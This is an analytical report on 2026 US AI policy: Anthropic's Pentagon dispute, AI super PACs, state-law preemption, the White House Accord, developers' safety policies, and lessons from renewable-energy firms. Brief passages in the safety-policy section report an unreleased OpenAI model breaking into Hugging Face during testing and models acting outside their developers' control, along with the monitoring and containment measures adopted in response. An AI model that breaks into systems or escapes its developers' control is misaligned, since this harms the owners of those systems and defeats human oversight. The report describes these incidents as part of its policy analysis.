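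In November 2025, a few weeks after Sacks's attack, Anthropic also hired Fierce Government Relations, a lobbying firm with strong Republican connections. The firm's *Lobbying Registration* names a special assistant to Trump from his first term and a former policy director for Elise Stefanik, a senior House Republican. The subjects it lists include Trump's AI Action Plan, export controls, energy and AI safety.

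The company still had some access to government officials despite political hostility. According to Axios, its lobbyists met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department in the second quarter of 2026, the same quarter in which Commerce ordered two of the company's models off the market. The meetings do not show that the company influenced policy.

### The rival election groups

A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in 2026, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

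Leading the Future favors light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. NOTUS reported that it launched in August 2025 and, with affiliated groups, raised $125 million by the end of that year. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

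Public First is a network that supports stronger AI safeguards. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead its arms, and Anthropic is its main funder. Anthropic gave $40 million in two equal donations to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, and Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

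Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred Public First Action, a nonprofit, from spending the company's money on elections. But Earle reports that Public First Action gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting a candidate. Both reports can be true if the $3 million came from other donors. The restriction probably made little practical difference, because Anthropic's $40 million for advocacy let the nonprofit spend more of its other money on campaigns.

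The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, ran for the House. The networks spent at least $21 million on him, more than 40% of their primary spending. The table shows that race and some of the closest ones in November, mostly from Sataua's account. The North Carolina figure covers only the primary and comes from Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026).

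| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), with another pro-industry group | – | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
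| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st | at least $500,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | – | Buckhout conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Bores's defeat was a costly failure for Public First but hardly a vote against AI safety, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In Florida, the group that wants more regulation backed the Republican and the group that wants less backed the Democrat, which suggests that AI safety doesn't belong to one party.

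AI groups of all kinds spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in 2026. Groups can make such spending look effective by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC did this. Its candidates won all 74 races with a clear or likely favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that candidates backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election.

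The 2026 midterms reveal little about either network's appeal to voters. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so most Republicans in close races would probably have lost no matter who paid for their advertising. Voters also cared about data centers, which they rejected in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, enough to worry a member of Congress considering supporting a strict AI bill.

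### The attempts to override state AI laws

Because Congress had passed no general law on advanced AI, states wrote the first binding rules. Developers reasonably complain that these rules vary, since states can set different deadlines for reporting the same incident. A federal law that overrode state laws, which is called preemption, would solve that problem, but if the federal law were weak, it would also remove the only strong rules there are.

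Republican leaders first tried to preempt state AI laws in the summer of 2025, and the Senate voted the measure down 99 to 1. They tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill, but Congress left the provision out. Trump could not repeal state laws by executive order, so he used one that December to direct the Justice Department to challenge them in court and to threaten some states' federal broadband funding.

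In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan proposed federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year override of state laws as a compromise, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would have replaced state laws on the most advanced models, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but not laws on child safety.

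Anthropic then proposed something similar. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes what it would do:

- It would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law.
- Outside evaluators would assess developers, but they could certify themselves and would not have to meet any federal standard.
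- To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view.
- The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do, but the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

Hashim thought the bill might make it even harder to stop a dangerous model. He gave it credit for its rules on company security and on models that escape containment, but considered it much weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

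This draft fits poorly with the charge of regulatory capture, because a company trying to crush competitors with costly rules would not let them choose undemanding auditors. The court requirement looks more like a reaction to June, when Commerce took Fable 5 off the market by letter, without a hearing. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic had become more worried about officials enforcing rules against it than about whether they could enforce rules against everyone. Developers have good reason to want protection from arbitrary orders, but that protection would also make it slower to stop a reckless rival.

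By December, no attempt at preemption had succeeded. SB 53 remained in force, and the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect in January.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Meanwhile, the administration had itself started asking developers for safeguards. In June, Trump signed an order encouraging them to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

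On September 29, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. The Accord had no dates until December 3, when officials and company representatives agreed on some. A Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives two deadlines.

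By December 31, 2026, each company should:

- form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models
- announce how it will introduce internal controls, including controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways

By January 31, 2027, it should:

- have minimum standards for those controls in place
- aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it is keeping to the Accord

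The commitments are not legally binding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and the agreement has no penalties for missed deadlines. Each company hires its own auditor, so a developer could choose a lenient one. Still, the companies have some reason to comply, because they made public promises to a president who had recently shown he was willing to act against a developer.

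Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force that oversees the Accord. The commission has an open inquiry involving Anthropic, so one of the officials supervising the company's promises also leads an agency investigating it. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that the task force's job includes preventing "overregulation." The task force is therefore unlikely to turn the Accord into strict rules by itself.

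### The bills before Congress

Only Congress can give these promises the force of law across the country. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that were under consideration by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

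| Proposal | Sponsors | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (D) | Independent organizations evaluate models, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (D) | A developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Government evaluators work inside companies, and developers are liable for unintended actions their models take against others |

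The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months, a long time when a leading developer may release several new models in a year.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Trahan had accepted preemption in June and July but dropped it from her revised bill, and Obernolte did not sign on to the new version. The main obstacle now is a lack of Republican support. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but they need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to enact a bill.

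The accusation of regulatory capture would be more plausible against the MONITOR Act than against SB 53. A developer with a large legal team can wait months for approval more easily than a new developer can, unless the law exempts smaller firms or sets a short deadline for decisions.

### Whether Anthropic lost its influence

Anthropic clearly lost influence at the Pentagon, where it no longer had a regular channel for warning officials about future models. It kept some access to the White House, but this did not prevent the June export order. It signed the Accord on the same terms as its rivals, and there is no sign that officials gave it a larger role in writing those terms.

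The evidence that the company made up for this through Congress and the states is weak. The state laws it favored did survive, and its $40 million paid for a group that defended them. But the Senate's 99-to-1 vote came before Anthropic had given Public First Action anything, and the group's best-funded candidate lost. When the company suggested overriding those laws in October, the next three major bills took the opposite approach. Lawmakers were willing to regulate more strictly than Anthropic had proposed, which suggests that they were not following its lead.

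The record better fits a third description, in which officials adopted policies like Anthropic's without becoming friendlier to the company. Outside auditors, testing before release and reports of serious incidents all became more common in law or official policy during 2026. Events probably contributed more to this than lobbying. Hashim credits a summer of incidents in which AI models acted outside their developers' control, along with public warnings from the companies' own employees. Voters in both parties had also wanted more regulation for some time.

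Anthropic may have influenced AI policy by showing that a company could publish a safety policy or let outsiders test its models and still grow quickly, though this effect is hard to measure. A lawmaker who hears that requiring these practices would destroy the industry can cite Anthropic as a counterexample, but that argument works only while Anthropic remains a leading developer.

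## How developers adapt and what happens to their safety commitments

Lobbying to change a law can take years, but a developer in a dispute with the government may have only days to respond. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days. A developer with so little time can accept the government's terms or refuse them and lose the government work. With more time, it can also describe its safety work as security work, move staff and sales abroad, or try to become too useful to exclude.

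### Accepting the terms

OpenAI began negotiating with the Pentagon on a Wednesday and signed that Friday, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts*. OpenAI published part of the agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added new language on March 2. Neither side has released Anthropic's 2025 contract or the drafts Anthropic refused, so the middle two columns below rely on Mowshowitz, who drew partly on private sources and openly sympathized with Anthropic.

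| Issue | What Anthropic wanted | What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful uses | "All lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No use without a person in the decision to kill | Human oversight and the ability to override or disable the system, "as appropriate" | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
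| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, including analysis of bulk data | Freedom to analyze large amounts of third-party and public data | No intentional domestic surveillance, including tracking people through purchased data (added March 2) |
| Technical controls | Assurances about its own safeguards and engineers | Still under negotiation | Cloud only, with safeguards that OpenAI runs and cleared OpenAI staff involved |

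OpenAI's wording on weapons is clearly weaker than what Anthropic wanted. It forbids only what existing rules already forbid, so the ban might cover less if the department relaxed its policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. Mowshowitz thinks this may be right for the weapons directive, which the contract cites by date, but not for the surveillance laws.

OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which a cloud-only contract rules out. Anthropic reportedly saw little value in this restriction, because its model would have run in the cloud anyway. A distant model could also control a weapon over a reliable data link.

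The two companies' terms are closer on surveillance. Late in the talks, Anthropic offered to allow work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), as long as it did not have to analyze bulk data on Americans. By Mowshowitz's account, the Pentagon gave way on much of the "as appropriate" language but insisted on the bulk data analysis. Days later, the Pentagon and OpenAI agreed to ban "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through data bought from companies. On an ordinary reading, that ban covers much of the analysis the Pentagon had just insisted on.

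A government lawyer might read the new language more narrowly than most people would. Brad Carson of the Public First network, which Anthropic funds, pointed out that "surveillance" has a narrow meaning in FISA and may not cover data the government has bought. "Tracking" and "monitoring" arguably imply watching someone over time, so an analyst who asked once which phones were near a certain street on a certain day might not break any rule. Carson still thought that the new language, applied in good faith, would go beyond current law.

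Anthropic and OpenAI differed mainly over who decides which uses are allowed. Anthropic wanted two bans that would hold even if the department considered a use lawful. OpenAI largely accepted the department's judgment of what is lawful and relies on its own technical safeguards to block the rest. That could give OpenAI more practical protection than Anthropic had, since Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see what military users typed, though Mowshowitz understood that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. But OpenAI's approach works only if the Pentagon tolerates refusals, and draft documents show officials asking for fewer of them.

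OpenAI gained classified work but faced a brief consumer backlash and gave up some control over lawful uses of its models. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

### Holding the restriction

Dario Amodei rejected the Pentagon's last offer, saying "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Rejects Latest Pentagon Offer, Escalating AI Feud*, 2026). Anthropic lost little revenue directly, but it has not been able to reverse its exclusion from military work.

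Anthropic had not kept every restriction it started with. Mowshowitz reports that it was willing to loosen parts of its 2025 contract as long as some version of the two exceptions survived. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reports that Amodei was talking to the Pentagon again within a week of the break. There is no sign that the company had dropped either exception by early December.

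Anthropic tightened the rules for its other customers. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes, which took effect on November 12, as clarifications prompted partly by misuse in weapons development and surveillance. IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Verge, reports that the weapons ban now covers arming drones, as well as software and components that make weapons work. It also reports that users may not track people without their consent or have Claude recommend whom the police should arrest.

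ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* quotes a clause that lets Anthropic tailor its restrictions to a government agency's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the public policy what Anthropic allows a particular agency to do. They know about the two military exceptions mainly because the company fought over them in public.

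### Describing safety as security

A developer can often keep the same safety work and give officials a different reason to value it. For example, testing whether a model can write malicious code, which researchers consider AI safety work, can be presented to a general as national defense. Britain's government had already made this change when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the promises Anthropic made to the Commerce Department in June were mostly about security.

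Anthropic has since announced a "Cyber Mission" to protect widely used computer systems. It has also pledged $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI. The pledge is three quarters of the most Anthropic could have earned from the Pentagon contract, but less than 0.1% of its annualized revenue. That is a small expense if it secures good relations with civilian agencies.

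Security language may have larger drawbacks for a developer in other areas. It fits weapons and hacking well, but it is less suited to the worry that companies will build AI systems that improve themselves faster than people can check them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still proposed legislation with "speed limits" on such self-improvement, alongside embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. He also wrote that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, an argument security officials already accept. But a speed limit would slow American companies, so he can't present it simply as a way to beat China.

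Officials also have more reason to control a technology once its maker calls it a security matter, as the June export order showed.

### Moving staff and sales abroad

Britain tried to benefit from the dispute. Staff at its science and technology department drew up proposals for Anthropic that included a larger London office and a second stock market listing there. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*, following the Financial Times, reported that the prime minister's office supported the work and that officials planned to present the proposals to Amodei when he visited in late May.

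In April Anthropic announced London office space for 800 people. *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (Shehadi, 2026) described the move as a possible "political signal" to Washington. The company had about 200 employees in Britain at the time, according to AI News, and may not fill the new space.

The British offer probably wasn't the main reason for the office. Anthropic announced the office weeks before the planned meeting, and a company usually looks for space on that scale months in advance. It had also hired former prime minister Rishi Sunak as an adviser in 2025, before the break with the Pentagon. Anthropic chose Nasdaq for its November share sale, and by early December it had not gone ahead with the proposed London listing. There is no good public evidence that foreign governments bought enough Claude to replace the lost American military work, or that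 they bought more because of the dispute.

A foreign office offers limited protection from American export controls. Under the June export order, British employees in London would have lost access to the two newest models along with British customers. To escape the controls, a developer would probably have to move its research, computing capacity and perhaps its legal home, and Anthropic relies mainly on American cloud suppliers. Staff abroad can still help the company win customers and hire researchers who can't get American visas.

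### Becoming too useful to exclude

SpaceX is the best test of whether being indispensable protects a supplier. On June 5, 2025, during a quarrel with SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, Trump suggested cancelling the federal contracts of Musk's companies. SpaceX's were worth about $22 billion. Musk threatened to retire the Dragon spacecraft, then withdrew the threat. Dragon was the only American vessel that could carry astronauts to the International Space Station, according to Citizen Digital's *Musk-Trump breakup puts $22 billion of SpaceX contracts at risk*.

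Within days of Trump raising the idea of cutting SpaceX's contracts, the General Services Administration began gathering "scorecards" from the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies, showing what each contract was worth and whether a rival could do the job for less. Tesla North's *Trump Wanted to Cut SpaceX Contracts, But Most Were Too 'Vital'* (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that officials found most of the contracts critical, and SpaceX kept them.

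The lack of a substitute clearly helped SpaceX, but the quarrel also cooled, so nobody knows how the company would have fared if it had lasted longer. Customers also have a strong reason to find a second supplier when they can't replace the first, and SpaceX's future business was less secure than its existing contracts. Pentagon officials considered giving it a smaller part in the planned "Golden Dome" missile defense system, according to Fox Business' *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam*. Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) reports that foreign governments were looking for alternatives to its satellites because they found Musk unpredictable. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, warned about relying on one person for important national security services.

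Anthropic also looked hard to replace in early 2026. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that it had been the first to put its models in the National Laboratories and to build custom versions for national security agencies. Mowshowitz wrote in early March that Claude was still the only language model running on classified networks, because OpenAI's and xAI's were not ready. Because of that position, Anthropic got a six-month phase-out instead of an immediate shutdown. But the Pentagon said it had moved most of the work elsewhere by mid-June.

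The time needed to build a substitute probably explains much of the difference. A defense secretary has more reason to exclude a supplier that can be replaced in six months than one that takes six years, when the secretary would bear the disruption and a successor would get the benefit. AI models may stay quick to replace as long as several companies make good ones.

Models that could find and exploit software flaws gave Anthropic another chance to become indispensable. By May, the White House was holding talks with the company, though the designation was still in force. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that officials were considering an executive action on government use of advanced AI that might also ease the dispute. Even the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after designating it, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

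None of this removed the designation. The models' hacking ability made them useful and won Anthropic supporters in several agencies, but in June it also led the Commerce Department to restrict the models.

### Whether pressure weakened the safety policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, in September 2023, relied on "if-then" commitments. If a model became capable enough to help make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

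On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone. The company's plans include a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of nonbinding public goals. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

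Anthropic's rewrite of its main safety policy seems only weakly connected to Hegseth's threat of the designation, although both came on the same day. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* dates one of the new goals to February 19, and a company is unlikely to rewrite its main safety policy in an afternoon. The rewrite also gave Hegseth nothing he had asked for, because the Pentagon wanted changes to usage restrictions, which Anthropic keeps in separate documents.

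Anthropic (2026) gave technical and political reasons for the change, along with the difficulty of acting alone. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available before such studies ended. Some of the safeguards it had planned might also be impossible for one company. The research organization RAND had described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

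Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) puts more emphasis on competition. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, though it acknowledges that this had not yet happened. A competing company also has an obvious commercial interest in dropping a promise that might force it to stop.

Anthropic called the political problem an "anti-regulatory political climate". It had hoped governments would eventually require similar safeguards of every developer, but federal officials had not. Politics therefore probably weakened the policy, but more through inaction than threats. A law binding every developer would have removed much of the competitive reason for the change, though it would not have made the biological tests clearer.

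Hostility could still affect whether developers can meet RAND's top security standard in the future. RAND thought meeting it would probably require help from the national security community, which a developer at odds with the Pentagon may find harder to get.

Anthropic revised the policy several more times in 2026, and the revisions it logged show no steady weakening (Anthropic, 2026). In April's version 3.1, the company stated more plainly that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. In May, the company redefined its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match the danger more closely. Version 3.4, from July, was still current when the company updated the policy's page on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

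In its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organization GovAI welcomed the extra transparency but noted that it still relied largely on the company's own reporting. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it won't fulfill, but feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

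The old promises were also meant to put pressure on the company's own staff. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023, says the first goal was to make developers move urgently on safeguards. A non-binding target may do this less well, but it can still work. Anthropic planned to build a system by January 2027 that could get past the company's safeguards at least as well as all the outside testers it paid through a reward program. It reported success in October, although it judged the result itself.

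OpenAI's changes had a different origin. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that in August the company began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Most of the framework dated from December 2023. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and an upcoming model, Astra, seemed close to the framework's "critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that Astra had reached that level, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

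OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated it. OpenAI responded by requiring monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its most capable models, which uses about 20% more computing power. It also paused about two weeks of training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the tighter safeguards to the break-in and to Astra's abilities, and officials don't appear to have forced the change.

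A developer on good terms with the Pentagon can also face accusations of weakening its safety work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed.

At the end of 2026, Anthropic acted more strictly than its revised policy might suggest. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is a better test of the company than most of its written goals because customers can easily check whether a new model is on sale. But it covers general release, not necessarily training, and it is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it at any time.

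## What happened to renewable-energy firms when administrations changed

American wind and solar companies have a much longer record than Anthropic, a single company whose dispute with the Pentagon isn't over. Their record covers many firms and five presidents. Like safety-focused developers, they needed a lot of capital before they could earn much, presented their product as good for the public as well as for investors, and became a Democratic cause in the eyes of many voters. Trump has been openly hostile to wind power in particular.

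### The wind tax credit and its lapses

Since 1992, the main federal subsidy for wind power has been the production tax credit. It reduces a wind farm owner's taxes for each unit of electricity the farm generates in its first ten years. In 2013, the credit was worth up to 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA). Congress always gave the credit an end date. Whenever it expired, Congress eventually renewed it, according to RMI, an energy research organization.

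Installations fell sharply around each lapse. The figures below for 2000 to 2004 come from EC&M's *Blowing It*, those for 2012 and 2013 from Evwind's *U.S. Wind Energy Construction Booms After 92 Percent Drop in 2013*, and the one for 2014 from Inside Climate News' *Wind Industry, Riding Tax-Credit Rollercoaster, Reports Year of Growth*.

| Slump year | Installed the year before (megawatts) | Installed in the slump year | Fall | Installed the year after |
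|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | – | 43 | – | about 1,700 |
| 2002 | about 1,700 | 410 | 76% | about 1,700 |
| 2004 | about 1,700 | 480 | 72% | 1,400 to 2,500 (forecast) |
| 2013 | 13,131 | 1,084 | 92% | 4,850 |

Between April and June 2013, according to RMI, developers put up no large turbines at all.

None of these slumps followed the inauguration of a president who disliked wind power. The credit expired in 1999 under Bill Clinton, twice under George W. Bush, and again at the start of 2013 under Barack Obama, who strongly supported it. In its *Wind Energy Outlook 2002* (2002), the industry's trade association, AWEA, blamed the lapse at the end of 2001 on "Congressional gridlock." The lapses are therefore evidence about the effects of uncertainty, which can hurt a business even when nobody in government wants to harm it.

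Uncertainty matters because a developer can't recover the cost of a wind farm by taking it down. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would be worth $130 million with the tax credit but only $90 million without it. If the chance of renewal is 50%, a developer who builds now will make $10 million on average. A developer who waits for Congress to decide, and builds only if the credit is renewed, will make $30 million half the time and nothing otherwise, or $15 million on average. Waiting is better unless the delay costs more than $5 million, so the developer stops work even though the project is profitable on average. Ben Bernanke, now one of Anthropic's trustees, made this argument about investment in 1983.

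### Why the slumps look worse than they were

In the early years, a wind farm qualified for the tax credit only if it was finished before the credit expired. Developers therefore hurried to complete projects before each deadline, and the EIA attributes the high level of installations in 2012 to this rush. Installations fell in 2013 partly because some projects that would have been finished that year were already running.

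A hypothetical industry would build 7,000 megawatts a year if its tax credit were secure. If the credit is instead due to expire at the end of the first year, developers finish 4,000 megawatts early, so they build 11,000 in the first year and 3,000 in the second. Annual installations fall by 73%, but the two-year total is unchanged. If developers also permanently abandon another 1,000 megawatts, installations fall by 82%, but the lasting loss is only 7% of the original two-year total.

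Nobody knows how much the industry would have built with a secure credit, so we can't calculate the lost building from the actual figures. But the industry built an average of about 7,100 megawatts a year across 2012 and 2013, so 2013 alone, with its 92% fall, was not typical. Developers also had more than 12,000 megawatts under construction at the end of that year, a record. Congress had renewed the credit on new terms that let a project qualify by starting construction before the next deadline.

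Individual firms could still suffer badly. A blade factory that makes $20 million in a boom year and loses $15 million in a slump comes out ahead only if a bank will support it through the slump. After the credit expired at the end of 2003, companies laid off workers and stalled projects, according to FMLink's *2003 near-record year for wind power*. Many in the industry also believed that a consistent policy would have given wind a much larger share of US electricity by 2005. If they were right, the on-and-off policy did lasting damage by making it too risky to invest in factories and training, and we can't see that damage by comparing neighboring years.

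### Solyndra's failure under a friendly government

Solyndra, a California company that made solar panels for commercial rooftops, had strong support from the Obama administration. In September 2009 the Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan to help it build a factory. Solyndra filed for bankruptcy on September 6, 2011, after drawing $527 million of the loan. Private investors had put in about $1 billion more.

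The Congressional Research Service's *Market Dynamics That May Have Contributed to Solyndra's Bankruptcy* (2011) describes a steep fall in the price of polysilicon, the refined silicon used in ordinary solar panels. In early 2008 polysilicon cost as much as $460 a kilogram, which added nearly $3 to the cost of each watt of panel. Solyndra's cylindrical panels didn't use any, so they looked promising. Then suppliers expanded, and by August 2011 the price was about $51.50 a kilogram, or roughly a third of a dollar per watt. New manufacturers, many of them in China and Taiwan, added to the competition.

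The price of solar panels fell from more than $3.50 a watt in 2007 to about $1.15 in 2011. Solyndra had been selling its panels for $3.24 a watt while spending more than $6 a watt to make them. Even if it had reached its target price of $2.00 to $2.35 a watt, its panels would have cost at least 70% more than the average competitor's. Larger factories might have lowered Solyndra's costs, but the reduction would have had to be enormous.

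Politics affected Solyndra mostly through solar subsidy cuts by several European governments. European developers accounted for 71% of the company's announced supply agreements by value. After Spain capped its subsidy, the country's new solar capacity fell from 2,600 megawatts in 2008 to 145 in 2009.

Washington's support probably made Solyndra's failure more damaging. After a four-year investigation, the Energy Department's inspector general concluded that the company had misled officials to get its loan guarantee (Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, *The Department of Energy’s Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc*, 2015). Power Magazine's *OIG* adds that the department had missed chances to catch the errors, possibly because of political pressure. Republicans used Solyndra for years as an argument against green subsidies, which hurt the whole industry's reputation.

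A friendly government kept Solyndra going longer than private investors might have, but could not make its solar panels cheap. A safety-focused AI developer with expensive or inferior models would have the same problem even under a supportive president.

### Share prices after the 2016 and 2020 elections

Investors react to elections before a new president changes any law, so share prices can show what they expect. *Investor Rewards to Climate Responsibility* (Ramelli, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) examines two elections that pushed US climate policy in opposite directions. It covers companies in the Russell 3000, an index that represents roughly 98% of the value of the US stock market. One ratings provider supplied climate scores for 2,102 of these companies, and another supplied scores for 764.

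The event study compared companies in the same industry with different climate scores, adjusting for size, growth, profitability, debt, taxes and foreign sales. The tax adjustment matters because investors also expected Trump to cut corporate taxes. Companies scored high on "climate responsibility" if they were preparing for stricter rules, for example by setting targets to cut emissions. The researchers measured current emissions separately, so a large polluter with a serious plan could score well.

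| Event | Period | Extra return for climate-responsible companies (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Trump wins, November 2016 | First trading day | +0.44 |
| Trump wins, November 2016 | First three days | +1.39 |
| Trump wins, November 2016 | First ten days | +0.72 (not statistically significant) |
| Trump picks Scott Pruitt to run the Environmental Protection Agency, December 2016 | First ten days | +1.07 |
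| News networks call the election for Biden, November 2020 | First trading day | almost +2.2 |
| News networks call the election for Biden, November 2020 | First ten days | +3.1 |

Share prices of both high-emission and climate-responsible companies rose after Trump's 2016 victory. Those of climate-responsible companies rose again when he chose Scott Pruitt, a climate skeptic who had taken legal action against the Environmental Protection Agency 14 times, to lead the agency. The researchers propose a "boomerang" to explain the climate-responsible companies' gains. They think investors expected Trump's policies to provoke a reaction, so that a later president would regulate more strictly than Hillary Clinton would have, giving companies that had prepared an advantage.

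Two other results support this explanation. Financial analysts raised their 2017 and 2018 earnings forecasts for high-emission companies but left those for climate-responsible companies unchanged, so any benefit to the latter would have to come after 2018. The reward for climate responsibility was also larger for companies with long-term shareholders.

The 2020 result is weaker evidence. Climate-responsible shares did badly for three days while the outcome was in doubt, then rose when Biden won. That shows they benefited from a president who favored climate rules, but not that investors had foreseen him four years earlier. News about Covid vaccines also moved share prices that week. Betting markets had given Biden a 78% chance of winning, so prices already reflected much of the expected change.

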